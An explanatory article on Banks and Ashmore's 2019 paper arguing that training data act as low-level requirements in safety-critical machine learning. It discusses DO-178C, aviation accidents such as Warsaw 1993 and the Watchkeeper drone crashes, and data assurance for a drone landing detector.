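# Banks and Ashmore's "Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning" (2019)

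## The paper and the safety engineering it starts from

*Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (2019), by Alec Banks and Rob Ashmore, is a short position paper on how to justify confidence in machine learning where a failure could hurt people. Its main claim is that training data, the examples a learning algorithm uses to set a program's behaviour, serve the same purpose as detailed written requirements in ordinary safety-critical software, so any argument that the program is safe has to cover the data too. The paper contains no experiment. Banks and Ashmore draw on existing standards to identify nine areas in which developers need confidence in their data, and illustrate most of them with a fictional drone.

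Banks and Ashmore both worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. In 2019, Ashmore was a Dstl Fellow and a Programme Fellow of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York. *Alec Banks*, an undated profile from the London defence think tank RUSI, lists Banks as a Senior Principal Scientist at Dstl with research interests in dependable autonomy and system safety. The ministry sponsored the work, but according to a disclaimer at the end, the paper should not be taken as the ministry's view or its current or future policy.

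The paper appeared at SafeAI, a workshop held in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 as part of AAAI-19, a large annual conference on AI research. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped to organise the workshop, reports in its notice *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) that the event included 22 papers and covered topics from safety engineering to regulation and standards. The programme in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019) lists the paper in Session 4, "Safety-Related AI Requirements and Characteristics", with one other paper.

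### From a requirement to code

In safety engineering, assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system does what it must to be safe. For conventional software, much of that evidence concerns how engineers turned requirements for the whole system into code.

Engineers start with a system requirement, work out which part of it the software must deliver, and write that part down as high-level requirements (HLRs). In *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, who runs the certification company Verocel, told Wong that an HLR describes how the software should behave at its boundary with the system and need not reflect how the code is organised. The engineers then refine the HLRs into low-level requirements (LLRs), which should be detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly, with nothing left to interpret. Banks and Ashmore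 say an HLR covers what the design needs and an LLR covers how to implement it, often with pseudo-code or mathematical formulae to remove ambiguity.

The engineers also record how the levels connect, which is called traceability. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, the links run from HLR to LLR to source code and back up again, according to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. A reviewer can then spot a requirement that nobody implemented, or code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

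### The thrust-reverser example

A complete set of links doesn't show that the detailed requirements still mean what the original one meant. Ashmore illustrated the problem in 2019 with thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records in *Boeing 767-300ER* that on 26 May 1991 a reverser on a Lauda Air flight deployed without a command during the climb out of Bangkok. The aircraft broke up, and all 223 people on board died.

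In *The importance of intent*, a University of York blog post, Ashmore starts from the function that thrust reversers should be available only while the aircraft is on the ground. Programmers can't code this until someone decides how software could tell that an aircraft is on the ground. Ashmore's first design has a weight-on-wheels switch on each of the two main undercarriage struts, and reports "on ground" when both give a positive signal.

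But the requirement has to hold when equipment breaks as well. If damage silences one switch, the aircraft can be rolling down the runway with its reversers locked. So Ashmore adds a condition: a signal from one switch will do, provided that the wheel on that side is rotating above a threshold speed. Let $L$ and $R$ stand for signals from the left and right switches, $v_L$ and $v_R$ for the wheel speeds, and $\theta$ for the threshold. If the new condition is an alternative to the old one, the software now declares "on ground" when

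$$(L \text{ and } R)\ \text{ or }\ (L \text{ and } v_L > \theta)\ \text{ or }\ (R \text{ and } v_R > \theta).$$

The formula can also fail in bad weather. In a crosswind the aircraft may land banked, with weight on only one strut. On a wet runway a wheel can aquaplane, sliding over the water without turning properly. The formula still works if only one of these happens, because a banked landing on a dry runway triggers one switch and spins a wheel, while a level landing on a wet runway triggers both switches. If both happen, $R$ is true, $L$ is false and $v_R$ is below $\theta$, so every term fails although the aircraft is already on the runway.

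The repair also has a drawback that Ashmore doesn't discuss. Each alternative adds another way for the software to register "on ground" wrongly. Wheels keep spinning for a while after take-off, so a switch stuck on could now satisfy the formula in the air.

Ashmore names no accident, but this combination of bank and water occurred when Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly use the flight as their example of engineers losing the intent of a requirement between one level and the next. The Airbus A320's software allowed the thrust reversers to deploy only when both main struts were carrying load. The crew had banked to the right against an expected crosswind, and the right gear touched first. According to the official accident report, reproduced online by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the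 left gear touched down nine seconds later and about 755 metres further on, with 1,275 metres of runway left. The aircraft ran off the end and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

Hawkins and colleagues stress that the software did what its specification called for. It used load on both struts as the test for being on the ground, and in that weather the aircraft was on the runway before both struts carried enough load. (They give the necessary load as over 12 tons on each side; the accident report gives 6,300 kg per strut.) But the investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause. The crew landed fast, with a tailwind well over the limit, and did not go around. The investigators treated the braking logic as a design feature that made matters worse. Warsaw is therefore good evidence that software can meet its detailed requirements without achieving the purpose of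 the high-level one, but weaker evidence that better requirements would have prevented the accident.

Hawkins and colleagues think it is impossible in practice to put every detail into the high-level requirement at the start, because later design decisions create the need for details that nobody could have known earlier. For instance, aquaplaning becomes a problem for the reverser software only once somebody has decided to rely on wheel speed. Each time engineers derive a more detailed requirement, they therefore have to check that it still serves the purpose of the original.

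### The 4+1 principles

Preserving intent is one of five principles that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly drew in 2013 from the software safety standards of several industries. Banks and Ashmore label them P1 to P4 and P4+1. Most of the cases below come from the 2013 paper.

- **P1: identify safety requirements at the system level.** Engineers work out how the software could contribute to a hazard and write requirements against that. Some infusion pumps read one key press as several, so that a rate of 10 mL an hour could become 100. A general demand for "correct" software could easily overlook this failure.
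- **P2: maintain the intent of those requirements throughout decomposition.** This is the principle that the Warsaw landing illustrates.
- **P3: show that the implementation satisfies the requirements.** NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander because its software shut down the descent engines too early. Testing had not stressed the software enough with brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.
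- **P4: identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces.** On a Boeing 777 out of Perth in 2005, a navigation unit was ignoring a failed accelerometer, as its specification required. But a restart wiped out the record of the fault, and when the backup accelerometer failed as well, the software went back to the broken one.
- **P4+1: match the level of confidence to the risk.** The 777's primary flight computer has nothing behind it if it fails, so it needed the most rigorous evidence. The computerised protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station has an independent hard-wired system behind it, and could make do with less.

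P4+1 has its odd label because it cuts across the other four and governs how much evidence each of them needs.

Hawkins and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate principles they had already drawn from the standards, so the cases can't show that five principles are enough. Their comparison of the principles with the standards is more useful here. They found that all the standards cover P3 well. For P2, they found that the standards require links between requirements but are weak on recording the reasoning behind a link, which would show the intent. For example, a reverser rule that reads "both struts loaded" can be fully traced to "only on the ground" even if nobody recorded the reasoning that connects them.

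### What DO-178C requires of a low-level requirement

Banks and Ashmore turn to DO-178C, an aviation document that the standards body RTCA issued in December 2011, for a more detailed account of what makes an LLR good. They judge it general enough for most safety-related software. It is not law in the United States, where the FAA accepts it as one means of showing compliance and allows others (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). An applicant who chooses DO-178C must, however, follow it in all applicable respects.

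DO-178C sets objectives, suggests activities for meeting them, and describes the evidence that would show they have been met. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect a software fault could have on the aircraft. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, counts 71 at Level A, where failure could be catastrophic, 69 at Level B and 63 at Level C. Level E, where failure has no effect on safety, has none. Banks and Ashmore take seven properties from the objectives that concern LLRs.

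| Label | Property | In plain words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | Compliant with HLRs | The detailed requirement delivers what the high-level one calls for. |
| R2 | Accurate and consistent | It is precise, and it contradicts no other requirement. |
| R3 | Compatible with the target computer | It suits the machine that will run the software in service, which is often not the one the developers used. |
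| R4 | Verifiable | A test, review or analysis can settle whether the software meets it. |
| R5 | Conforming to standards | Its authors followed the project's rules for writing requirements, or justified any departure. |
| R6 | Traceable | A recorded link connects it to the HLR it came from. |
| R7 | Algorithmically correct | Its formulas and procedures give the right results, including at points where the output jumps. |

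The full set of seven objectives applies only to the more critical software. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA analysis of DO-178C for the FAA, show that objectives for LLRs start to apply at Level C, and that Level B adds objectives on verifiability and on compatibility with the target computer. Level B also requires independence for R1, R2 and R7, which means that someone other than whoever wrote the requirements must do the checking.

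The same analysis found some weaknesses in DO-178C, the source of the list. DO-178C doesn't define "accurate", so Holloway and Graydon had to assume that engineers have an agreed definition from elsewhere. In many places, neither DO-178C nor its supporting material explains why meeting a given group of objectives should be enough. Holloway also found an unstated underlying assumption that correct software will be safe, provided that a separate system safety process has identified the hazards and passed down the right requirements. R1 to R7 depend on that process, because an LLR can have all seven properties and still reproduce a mistake in its HLR.

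### Software that learns from examples

Supervised learning is a different way to build software. Developers collect examples that each pair an input with the right answer, called its label. For an on-ground detector, the input might be the strut loads and wheel speeds at one instant of a recorded landing, and the label might be "in the air" or "on the ground".

The developers also choose a structure, which for an artificial neural network means the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. A neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the network's answers are useless.

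A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights. It runs examples through the network, measures how far each answer falls from its label, and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error (backpropagation is the usual method for this calculation). It makes those changes and repeats the process many times. In symbols, if $f(x; w)$ is the network's output for input $x$ with weights $w$, training searches for weights that make the average error

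$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

small, where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $\ell$ is the measure of error.

The learning algorithm is an ordinary program, and engineers can write HLRs and LLRs for it in the usual way. It produces the trained model, which is the chosen structure filled in with weights, often thousands or millions, that nobody wrote by hand. A reviewer reading the model file would find no line that corresponds to "both struts loaded". Banks and Ashmore attribute the model's behaviour to the training data in combination with the learning algorithm and the structure.

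Ashmore explains in the University of York post that the method is attractive because developers can use it when they can collect or produce examples of the right behaviour but can't describe it precisely. Ashmore still thinks it is worth working through a requirement as in the reverser example, even if nobody then writes formal LLRs. This gives developers a list of cases (the damaged switch, the banked landing and the wet runway), and they can ask how the training data represent each one and how their verification deals with it. Ashmore concedes that they may struggle to answer with confidence, because data on some system failures are hard to get and some would be unethical to collect.

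## The claim that training data act as the low-level requirements

Banks and Ashmore argue for treating training data as LLRs in four steps:

1. Machine learning belongs in safety-related software only where nobody can write down the exact behaviour they want.
2. Such software therefore has no LLRs, because an LLR describes exact behaviour.
3. The training data determine how the trained model behaves, in combination with the learning algorithm and the network's structure.
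4. The data can therefore count as "an abstract form of the LLR", and developers have to assure them as they would assure LLRs.

The argument covers only the behaviour that the model learns. Banks and Ashmore leave the learning algorithm's code to ordinary methods. Those methods are necessary, but they don't address errors in the training data. A perfectly coded algorithm will still produce a dangerous on-ground detector from wrongly labelled recordings.

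The first premise comes from Salay and Czarnecki's *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which turns it into a rule for car makers. Developers may use machine learning only if a conventional program couldn't acceptably do the job; otherwise, they must write the program. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" qualifies for machine learning because nobody can list the conditions that make something a pedestrian. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" doesn't qualify, because suitable sensors and ordinary signal processing can do it. Ashmore's thrust-reverser formula would also have to be programmed conventionally.

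### The verdict on the 4+1 principles

Banks and Ashmore compare the 4+1 principles with 2019 practice and conclude that developers could arguably satisfy only P1 and P4+1. P2 is a problem because engineers can't specify the exact behaviour in LLRs, so they have no detailed statement to compare with the original intent. P3 is a problem because verification can't assure the exact behaviour either. P4 is a problem because engineers can't predict the model's behaviour well enough to identify the hazards it might introduce.

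Banks and Ashmore's judgement that P1 can be met is easy to accept, since engineers can work out what a whole system must do to be safe whatever software it contains. Their judgement that P4+1 can be met is more surprising, and they give no reason for it. P4+1 requires confidence in proportion to risk. A developer can work out how much confidence a function needs, but reaching that level for a high-risk function takes the evidence that is missing under P2, P3 and P4. The judgement about P4+1 seems right only for low-risk functions, or if setting a target for confidence is enough to meet the principle.

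Treating data as LLRs mainly helps with P2. Banks and Ashmore say that covering every principle would be too much for a short paper, and they limit themselves to the step from HLR to LLR. Good data could show that developers preserved the intent of the HLR in what they gave the model to learn from. They couldn't show that the model learned it, or that it learned nothing dangerous as well. (The paper's conclusion is a little bolder, and suggests that developers may be able to claim correct implementation through the data too.)

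Banks and Ashmore also mention that monitors or alternative controls elsewhere in the system could contain the model's behaviour, which would avoid some of these problems. They warn that this could cancel the benefit of using machine learning, but don't explain how. The likely reason is that a monitor usually needs its own rule. A loose rule catches only gross errors, while one strict enough to catch every dangerous answer will probably also block good answers in the difficult cases that were the reason for using machine learning. If engineers could write a rule that blocked every dangerous answer and no good ones, they would be close to programming the function by hand.

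### The same data can produce different models

DO-178C defines LLRs as requirements "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information" (quoted in Aravantinos and Diehl's *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). Training data alone don't meet this definition. According to the third premise, the algorithm and the structure also matter. Developers also have to choose the starting weights, the order of the examples and other settings. If they change one of these, the same data will usually give a different model.

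In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) took networks already trained on a large collection of photographs, gave each a new last layer with random weights, and trained the whole network on medical images. They did this 50 times for every combination of dataset and network design, changing only the random weights in the last layer. With two exceptions, statistical tests couldn't distinguish the accuracy of the resulting networks from that of the best one in their group. Yet the networks disagreed about individual patients. Across the combinations, the share of images that got more than one diagnosis ranged from 1.2% (blood cells) to 50% (breast ultrasound).

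An image is included in that count if even one of the 50 networks disagrees with the rest, so two networks picked at random would disagree on a smaller share of images. Disagreement fell when accuracy rose. On breast ultrasound, a larger network design raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed grew by 12.8 percentage points.

Networks that give the same answer can also rely on different features of the input. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on identical data, varying one source of randomness at a time. They estimated which features each network relied on and found such cases among networks of similar accuracy. These networks may well give different answers on inputs that the data don't cover.

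The word "abstract" gives Banks and Ashmore a partial answer, since two programmers can also write different code from one low-level requirement. But both programs must produce the output the requirement prescribes for every input it covers, whereas two networks can match all the training examples and still give a new patient different diagnoses.

A better reply is to widen the claim. Aravantinos and Diehl, writing a month before the SafeAI workshop, replaced LLRs and software architecture with three things: the training dataset, the network's structure and a "learning configuration" that records everything else, including random seeds and hardware versions. Together these uniquely determine the trained network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a later report that the consultancy Adelard wrote for Dstl, with Banks on the distribution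 list, also widens the claim. It treats training data and learning parameters together as the source of most or all low-level functional requirements.

This wider package repairs the definition, but it includes things that aren't requirements in any normal sense. A random seed of 7, for example, helps determine what the model does but doesn't specify what it should do, so nobody can say whether the seed complies with "available only on the ground". A programmer builds from an LLR, and a reviewer checks the result against it. The wider package is enough to build a model from, but that doesn't establish that anyone can check a model against it.

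### Examples leave most cases open

Ashmore's on-ground formula gives an answer for every combination of switch signals and wheel speeds, including combinations that no aircraft has ever recorded. A dataset of $n$ labelled recordings gives answers only at $n$ points,

$$f(x_i) = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

and where the inputs are continuous, infinitely many functions $f$ satisfy all of these equations. Training settles on one function, which may not even fit every point. If no recording contains a banked landing on a wet runway, the model's answer for that case depends on how it happens to generalise.

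Salay and Czarnecki supplied the paper's first premise but reject its conclusion. They argue that a training set can't adequately replace a specification, because it is always incomplete and may not represent the possible inputs, whereas a specification can cover infinitely many cases. They add that training can't also serve as verification, since its whole purpose is to make the model fit the examples.

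Banks and Ashmore also estimated how losing the specification affects testing under ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for functional safety, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. They found that 97% of the testing methods still apply when there is a specification but people can't interpret the model, compared with 52% when there is no specification, even if people can interpret the model.

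Engineers can at least write a requirement that covers unseen inputs on average. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a model's probability of failure as

$$\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x),$$

where $\Pr_X(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ occurs in service and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all possible inputs, so engineers can bound it but can't calculate it exactly. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, derives a limit for an aircraft system that detects no-entry signs on the airfield. The safety assessment allows a missing alert at most $10^{-3}$ times per flight hour. From this Pai arrives at a budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight for the learned component, and then at a limit on how often the network may miss a sign in a single image. This is a proper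 written requirement, though it differs from an LLR in that it prescribes no answer for any particular image.

The most promising defence of the claim about data is that data can serve as LLRs only under written requirements that state what the data must cover. *Engineering Problems in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) takes this position in its analysis of quality measures. It calls sample data "inductive" requirements and judges them by how much of the written, "deductive" requirements they cover. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), by Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, mostly from aerospace and rail companies, accepts that a dataset may even be the complete specification where people can specify behaviour only through pairs of inputs and outputs. But it replaces strict completeness with a statistical criterion for sampling.

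The HLR is often too general to provide this control. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example "The function shall recognize obstacles in urban context". Every picture in an urban dataset traces to that sentence equally well, so the trace doesn't justify any picture in particular. They propose adding a document between the HLR and the data, called a "domain coverage model", that divides the urban context into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on. Developers can then link each picture to a part of the model and look for parts with few or no pictures.

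Developers can also write down some of the behaviour itself, which weakens the second premise. Salay and Czarnecki call for the strongest partial specification that developers can produce, alongside written requirements for the dataset. Nobody can define a pedestrian completely, but anything over eight feet tall almost certainly isn't one, and moving a pedestrian sideways in the picture shouldn't change the classification. Statements like these apply to every possible image. The first premise rules out complete LLRs, but developers can still write partial ones.

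Once the training data have requirements above them, they look less like low-level requirements and more like source code. Vogelsang and Borg interviewed data scientists for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) and concluded that training data, like code, need requirements that are specified and validated. In one case they report, people in a client organisation had entered data to do well under its incentive system, and the data didn't reflect reality. If those data were the requirements, a model that reproduced them faithfully would have met its requirements and still been useless. This supports Banks and Ashmore's practical advice to assure the data more than it supports their analogy.

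Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, draw nearly the opposite lesson. Since many models can come from the same training data, they argue that a certification case needs to trace only the final model and a "certification set" of test examples that its developers never see. This set provides an independent check that the training examples can't, but it may need to be very large. One of their illustrative requirements allows a system to miss the runway at most once in 10,000 approaches. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent and representative test approaches, even with no failures. They propose a statistical verifier to make the sampling more efficient.

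Developers of systems built on language models now use test data in a similar way. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes teams that encode requirements as reference datasets, scoring rubrics and thresholds, and check the system against them throughout its life. If a dataset is to be the standard for checking a model, data kept out of training are a better choice than the training data.

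### A rival mapping: the runway-sign classifier

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) puts the data one level higher, treating datasets as high-level requirements and the trained network as the low-level design, which includes the LLRs. The idea that a network can be an LLR goes back to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021), which borrowed it from model-based development. A trained network is a series of simple arithmetic operations with known weights, so a programmer can turn it into source code with little further information. It therefore comes much closer to the DO-178C definition of an LLR than training data do.

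The classifier finds and identifies airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. The 2023 study aimed at Level C for a version that could warn the crew or brake automatically, for instance when an aircraft crosses a holding position without clearance. This version runs two dissimilar networks in parallel. Different people built them, using different programming languages and network designs, and trained them on images from two flight simulators.

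A monitor compares the outputs. Each network reports the type of sign and draws a box around it, and the monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both report the same type and the boxes overlap enough. The measure of overlap for boxes $A$ and $B$ is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}.$$

Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. At that threshold, two boxes of equal size can pass when slightly less than half of their area overlaps. They did not base the threshold on an analysis of how far off a box can be before it becomes dangerous.

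This monitor doesn't need a written rule for what a sign looks like, so it partly avoids the problem that Banks and Ashmore raised. It still reduces availability to some extent, and it can't catch a mistake that both networks make. Lockfisch and colleagues found medical images that all 50 networks in a group got wrong. Those networks shared their data and design. Dissimilar networks should share fewer errors, but both runway datasets are made up of simulator images and could share unrealistic features.

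The data work is the more convincing part of the study. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote explicit requirements for the datasets, covering three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges of distance, height and sideways offset. They then tagged each image with the requirements it served, and a tool turned the tags into a table. Of 552 images, 228 show fair weather, 108 rain, 96 fog and only 48 snow. These total 480, so at least 72 images have no weather tag in the published table. The table lets a reviewer quickly spot the shortage of snow images and the missing tags, which would be impossible with an untagged folder of images.

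The study then goes through 23 objectives, not counting those for source code, that Level C adds to Level D in DO-178C and its supplement on model-based development. By the study's own count, the team met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network model instead of the final code, and justified five by the architecture of two networks and a monitor. The detailed analysis gives the architectural justification for only four of those five. It leaves the fifth, which concerns how software components exchange data and control, to traditional methods outside the study.

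One objective that depends on architecture is that LLRs be traceable to HLRs. Dmitriev and colleagues couldn't meet it directly, because nobody can link particular weights to particular functions. This is easier to excuse in their design because redundancy lets each network count as Level D within a Level C system, and, as Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel point out, DO-178C sets no objectives for LLRs at Level D.

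### Where the traceability gap ends up

*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) asked whether trace links for a learned component should point to parts of the network or to specific training examples, such as a million images of pedestrians crossing. Both mappings rely on the examples but put them at different points in the traceability chain.

| | Banks and Ashmore | Dmitriev and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
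| High-level requirement | Written statement | Datasets, built to written data requirements |
| Low-level requirement | Training data | Trained network |
| Source code | Trained network, by implication | Code that implements the network |
| Links people can follow | Written statement to data | Data requirements to datasets; network to code |
| Link nobody can follow in detail | Data to network | Data to network |

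Banks and Ashmore's mapping closes the gap between a written high-level requirement (HLR) and something detailed that people can inspect. The 2023 mapping does this through its data requirements, and also closes the gap between the low-level requirements (LLR) and the code. Neither mapping closes the gap between the data and the weights. This gap breaks the rule linking LLR to code in the first mapping, and the rule linking HLR to LLR in the second. Bloomfield and colleagues expect developers to manage only coarse links across this gap, to an entire network or a broad set of training data.

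Aravantinos and Diehl suggest recording the engineers' decisions instead. Developers would link each version of the network to the one before it, with a score to show that the change was an improvement. This would explain how the network came about, but not what its weights do. They also note that a developer could hand over the last version and pretend it was the first. SAFECOMP 2019 rejected their paper, and they published the reviews with it. One reviewer objected that tracing data to requirements gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil them, an objection that applies equally to both mappings.

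## The nine areas of confidence, applied to a drone's landing detector

Banks and Ashmore illustrate their nine areas with a fictional medium-sized drone that has to recognise when it has landed on an unprepared strip. They assume that the usual weight-on-wheels switch won't work on such ground. Instead, a neural network takes vertical and horizontal acceleration from an inertial navigation system, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed from an air data computer. It then classifies the aircraft as in the air, on approach, landing or landed.

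The high-level requirement (HLR) lists only these inputs and classes. It doesn't specify, for instance, whether "landing" begins when the aircraft levels off or when a wheel first touches the ground, so whoever labels the data has to decide.

The data start with recordings of a "suitable" light aircraft landing on various surfaces in various conditions. There would be few recordings, because flights are expensive and few people would land with sensors deliberately set to fail. A generative tool therefore models the recordings and produces a larger set of synthetic landings to train the network.

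### A real drone with a similar detector

The British Army's Watchkeeper drone, which Banks and Ashmore don't mention, had a hand-written detector for much the same task. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the manufacturer, Thales UK, dropped the mechanical switch because it had sometimes failed on an earlier drone and rough strips made damage more likely. The software that replaced it used height measured by laser, acceleration and pitch rate (how fast the nose rises or falls). PX4, an open-source autopilot, also detects landings using rules with fixed limits on airspeed, velocity and acceleration.

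So engineers can write rules for this task, and by Banks and Ashmore's own first premise that counts against using machine learning for it. But good rules are hard to write, as a Watchkeeper crash at Boscombe Down on 2 November 2015 showed. The software began looking for a touchdown once the laser altimeters read less than 1 metre. It then registered first contact if

$$a - q > 7$$

for a tenth of a second, where $a$ is a quantity calculated from the acceleration in m/s² and $q$ is the pitch rate in degrees per second. The reasoning was that the ground pushes the main wheels up just as the nose drops.

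The drone was 362 feet up when its lasers reflected off low cloud and the two altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres. It was also above its glide path and pitched down sharply to reach it. The pitch rate fell to −12 degrees per second, which met the condition. The software registered a touchdown, then a bounce, and at 325 feet it registered that the drone was on the ground.

False altimeter readings had triggered automatic aborts on two earlier landing attempts, but this time the crew had selected an override that prevented automatic aborts. The drone continued its approach, and about 7 metres above the runway its software started the post-landing routine, which pushes the nose down for steering. The drone hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees. Nobody was hurt.

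### Intent, bias and sufficiency

Banks and Ashmore set out how their nine areas correspond to R1 to R7, the properties that DO-178C asks of low-level requirements.

| Area | Developers need confidence that the data | Corresponding properties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D1 | relate to the intent of the HLR | R6 (traceable), R7 (algorithmically correct) |
| D2 | do not contain bias | R7 (algorithmically correct) |
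| D3 | are sufficient | R1 (compliant with HLRs) |
| D4 | are syntactically and semantically correct | R2 (accurate and consistent), R7 (algorithmically correct) |
| D5 | address normal and robustness behaviours | R1 (compliant with HLRs) |
| D6 | are self-consistent | R2 (accurate and consistent) |
| D7 | conform to standards | R5 (conforming to standards) |
| D8 | are compatible with the target computer | R3 (compatible with target computer) |
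| D9 | are verifiable | R4 (verifiable) |

Banks and Ashmore think D1 is straightforward for recorded landings, apart from unusual ones that someone should examine closely. This seems too optimistic, because the recordings come from a light aircraft rather than the drone. The jolt at touchdown depends on weight and undercarriage, and a pilot won't level off exactly as an automatic system does. The recordings are useful evidence about the drone only if the two aircraft produce similar readings, and Banks and Ashmore don't say how developers would establish that. For synthetic landings, they do ask for detailed knowledge of both the drone and the tool that generates them.

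The drone may meet many conditions that the recordings don't cover, which creates a risk of unintentional bias (D2). Banks and Ashmore warn that the generative tool amplifies this risk. Suppose 5 of 100 recorded landings were on wet ground, and the tool turns the 100 into 10,000 with the same proportions. The new set has 500 wet landings, but all of them are variations on the same five. If the wind was light during those five, the new set may contain no realistic landings on wet ground in a gale.

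Banks and Ashmore consider bias hard to detect in data and suggest looking for it in the trained model. They cite a method that trains a second, more transparent model to imitate the first. This approach is reasonable, but if the data are the requirements, developers would find out that their requirements were biased only after building the product.

The meaning of "bias" here is also unclear. If it means any difference between how often events occur in the data and how often they occur in service, D2 conflicts with D5, which calls for data on failures that may be very rare in service.

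For D3, developers need enough examples and enough variety, and Banks and Ashmore are particularly concerned about conditions with little data. Five surfaces, three degrees of wetness and four kinds of wind already make 60 combinations. Tagging each example, as the runway-sign team did, would show which combinations have too little data. Where developers can't collect the missing data, Banks and Ashmore suggest restricting the drone's use until more is available.

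Such a restriction works only if the operators know about it. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that Thales had limited Watchkeeper flights in certain cloud conditions at its Welsh test site since 2013, but had not told the Army's operators at Boscombe Down. Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, relayed the inquiry's view that the flawed software "still carries an undefined safety risk" unless someone could show that no other conditions would produce a false touchdown. This is a demand for sufficiency, which is as hard to meet with hand-written rules as with machine learning.

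### Correct data

Developers can use simple analysis tools to check syntactic correctness (D4), which concerns the structure and range of the data. Semantic correctness, which concerns what the data mean, is harder to check. A laser altimeter, for example, has no valid reading for most of a flight because the ground is out of range. The maker of Watchkeeper's altimeters gives an effective range of 1 to 50 metres. If the recording system stores a missing height as zero, the record passes a range check but wrongly puts the aircraft at ground level.

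Banks and Ashmore expect recorded data to be correct if developers use a formal recording process and strict configuration control. For synthetic data, developers also need to check that the distributions match the real world. The semantic tests should check for data poisoning, in which an attacker alters a small fraction of the training data, for instance by relabelling a few approaches over wet ground as "landed". Banks and Ashmore recommend published guidance on managing safety-related data and think tools for detecting poisoned data could strengthen the argument.

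Banks and Ashmore also want tests for examples where a small change in the inputs causes a large change in the output. A landing detector needs some of these large changes, because its answer has to switch at touchdown, when height and airspeed have barely changed. The test therefore has to distinguish wanted jumps from unwanted ones, so developers need at least a rough written description of where the switch should happen.

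### Failed sensors

D5 covers behaviour when something goes wrong. A sensor may give no reading, an absurd one, or one that is credible but wrong. Credible errors are probably the most dangerous because a range check won't catch them. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 200762* quotes an official inquiry into another Watchkeeper, which stalled and fell into the sea because its flight software used an inaccurate airspeed.

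Banks and Ashmore say developers have to decide how much failure the system should handle. They think it might be reasonable to expect one of the four inputs to fail at any given time. Their example is a landing in which the height reads 100 feet while everything else indicates a landing. They consider it unreasonable to expect three inputs to fail at once, and don't discuss two failing.

Both accelerations come from the same inertial navigation system, so a single fault there, such as a loss of power, can remove two of the network's four inputs. The network would be left with height and airspeed, which are nearly the same just before touchdown as just after it. It might then be unable to tell an approach from a landing, and the HLR doesn't define a class for uncertain cases.

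The assumption about three inputs also depends on the equipment. Each of Watchkeeper's navigation units supplies airspeed as well as accelerations, so a drone with only one unit could lose three of the four inputs through a single fault. Watchkeeper carries two units, which protects it if one fails. But duplication doesn't help when the same conditions affect both sensors in the same way, as cloud did with the two laser altimeters. Developers should therefore derive robustness cases from faults and conditions that could occur, and work out which inputs each would affect, instead of counting failed inputs.

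Training a network to cope with a wrong height can also make it mistake a gust for a touchdown. From the 100-foot example, the network learns that the other inputs can outweigh the altimeter, but a gust can produce similar accelerations when the aircraft really is at 100 feet. Watchkeeper's hand-written software had the same weakness. If the override was selected and the software detected an altimeter fault late in the approach, it ignored both altimeters and began looking for a touchdown at 20 metres instead of 1. The Defence Safety Authority links this wider window to the loss of a Watchkeeper in Wales in October 2014. FlightGlobal reports that turbulence led the software to register a touchdown while the drone was still 10 to 15 feet up, and that the drone then pitched into the ground. A training set that includes the 100-foot case would also need gusty approaches labelled "on approach".

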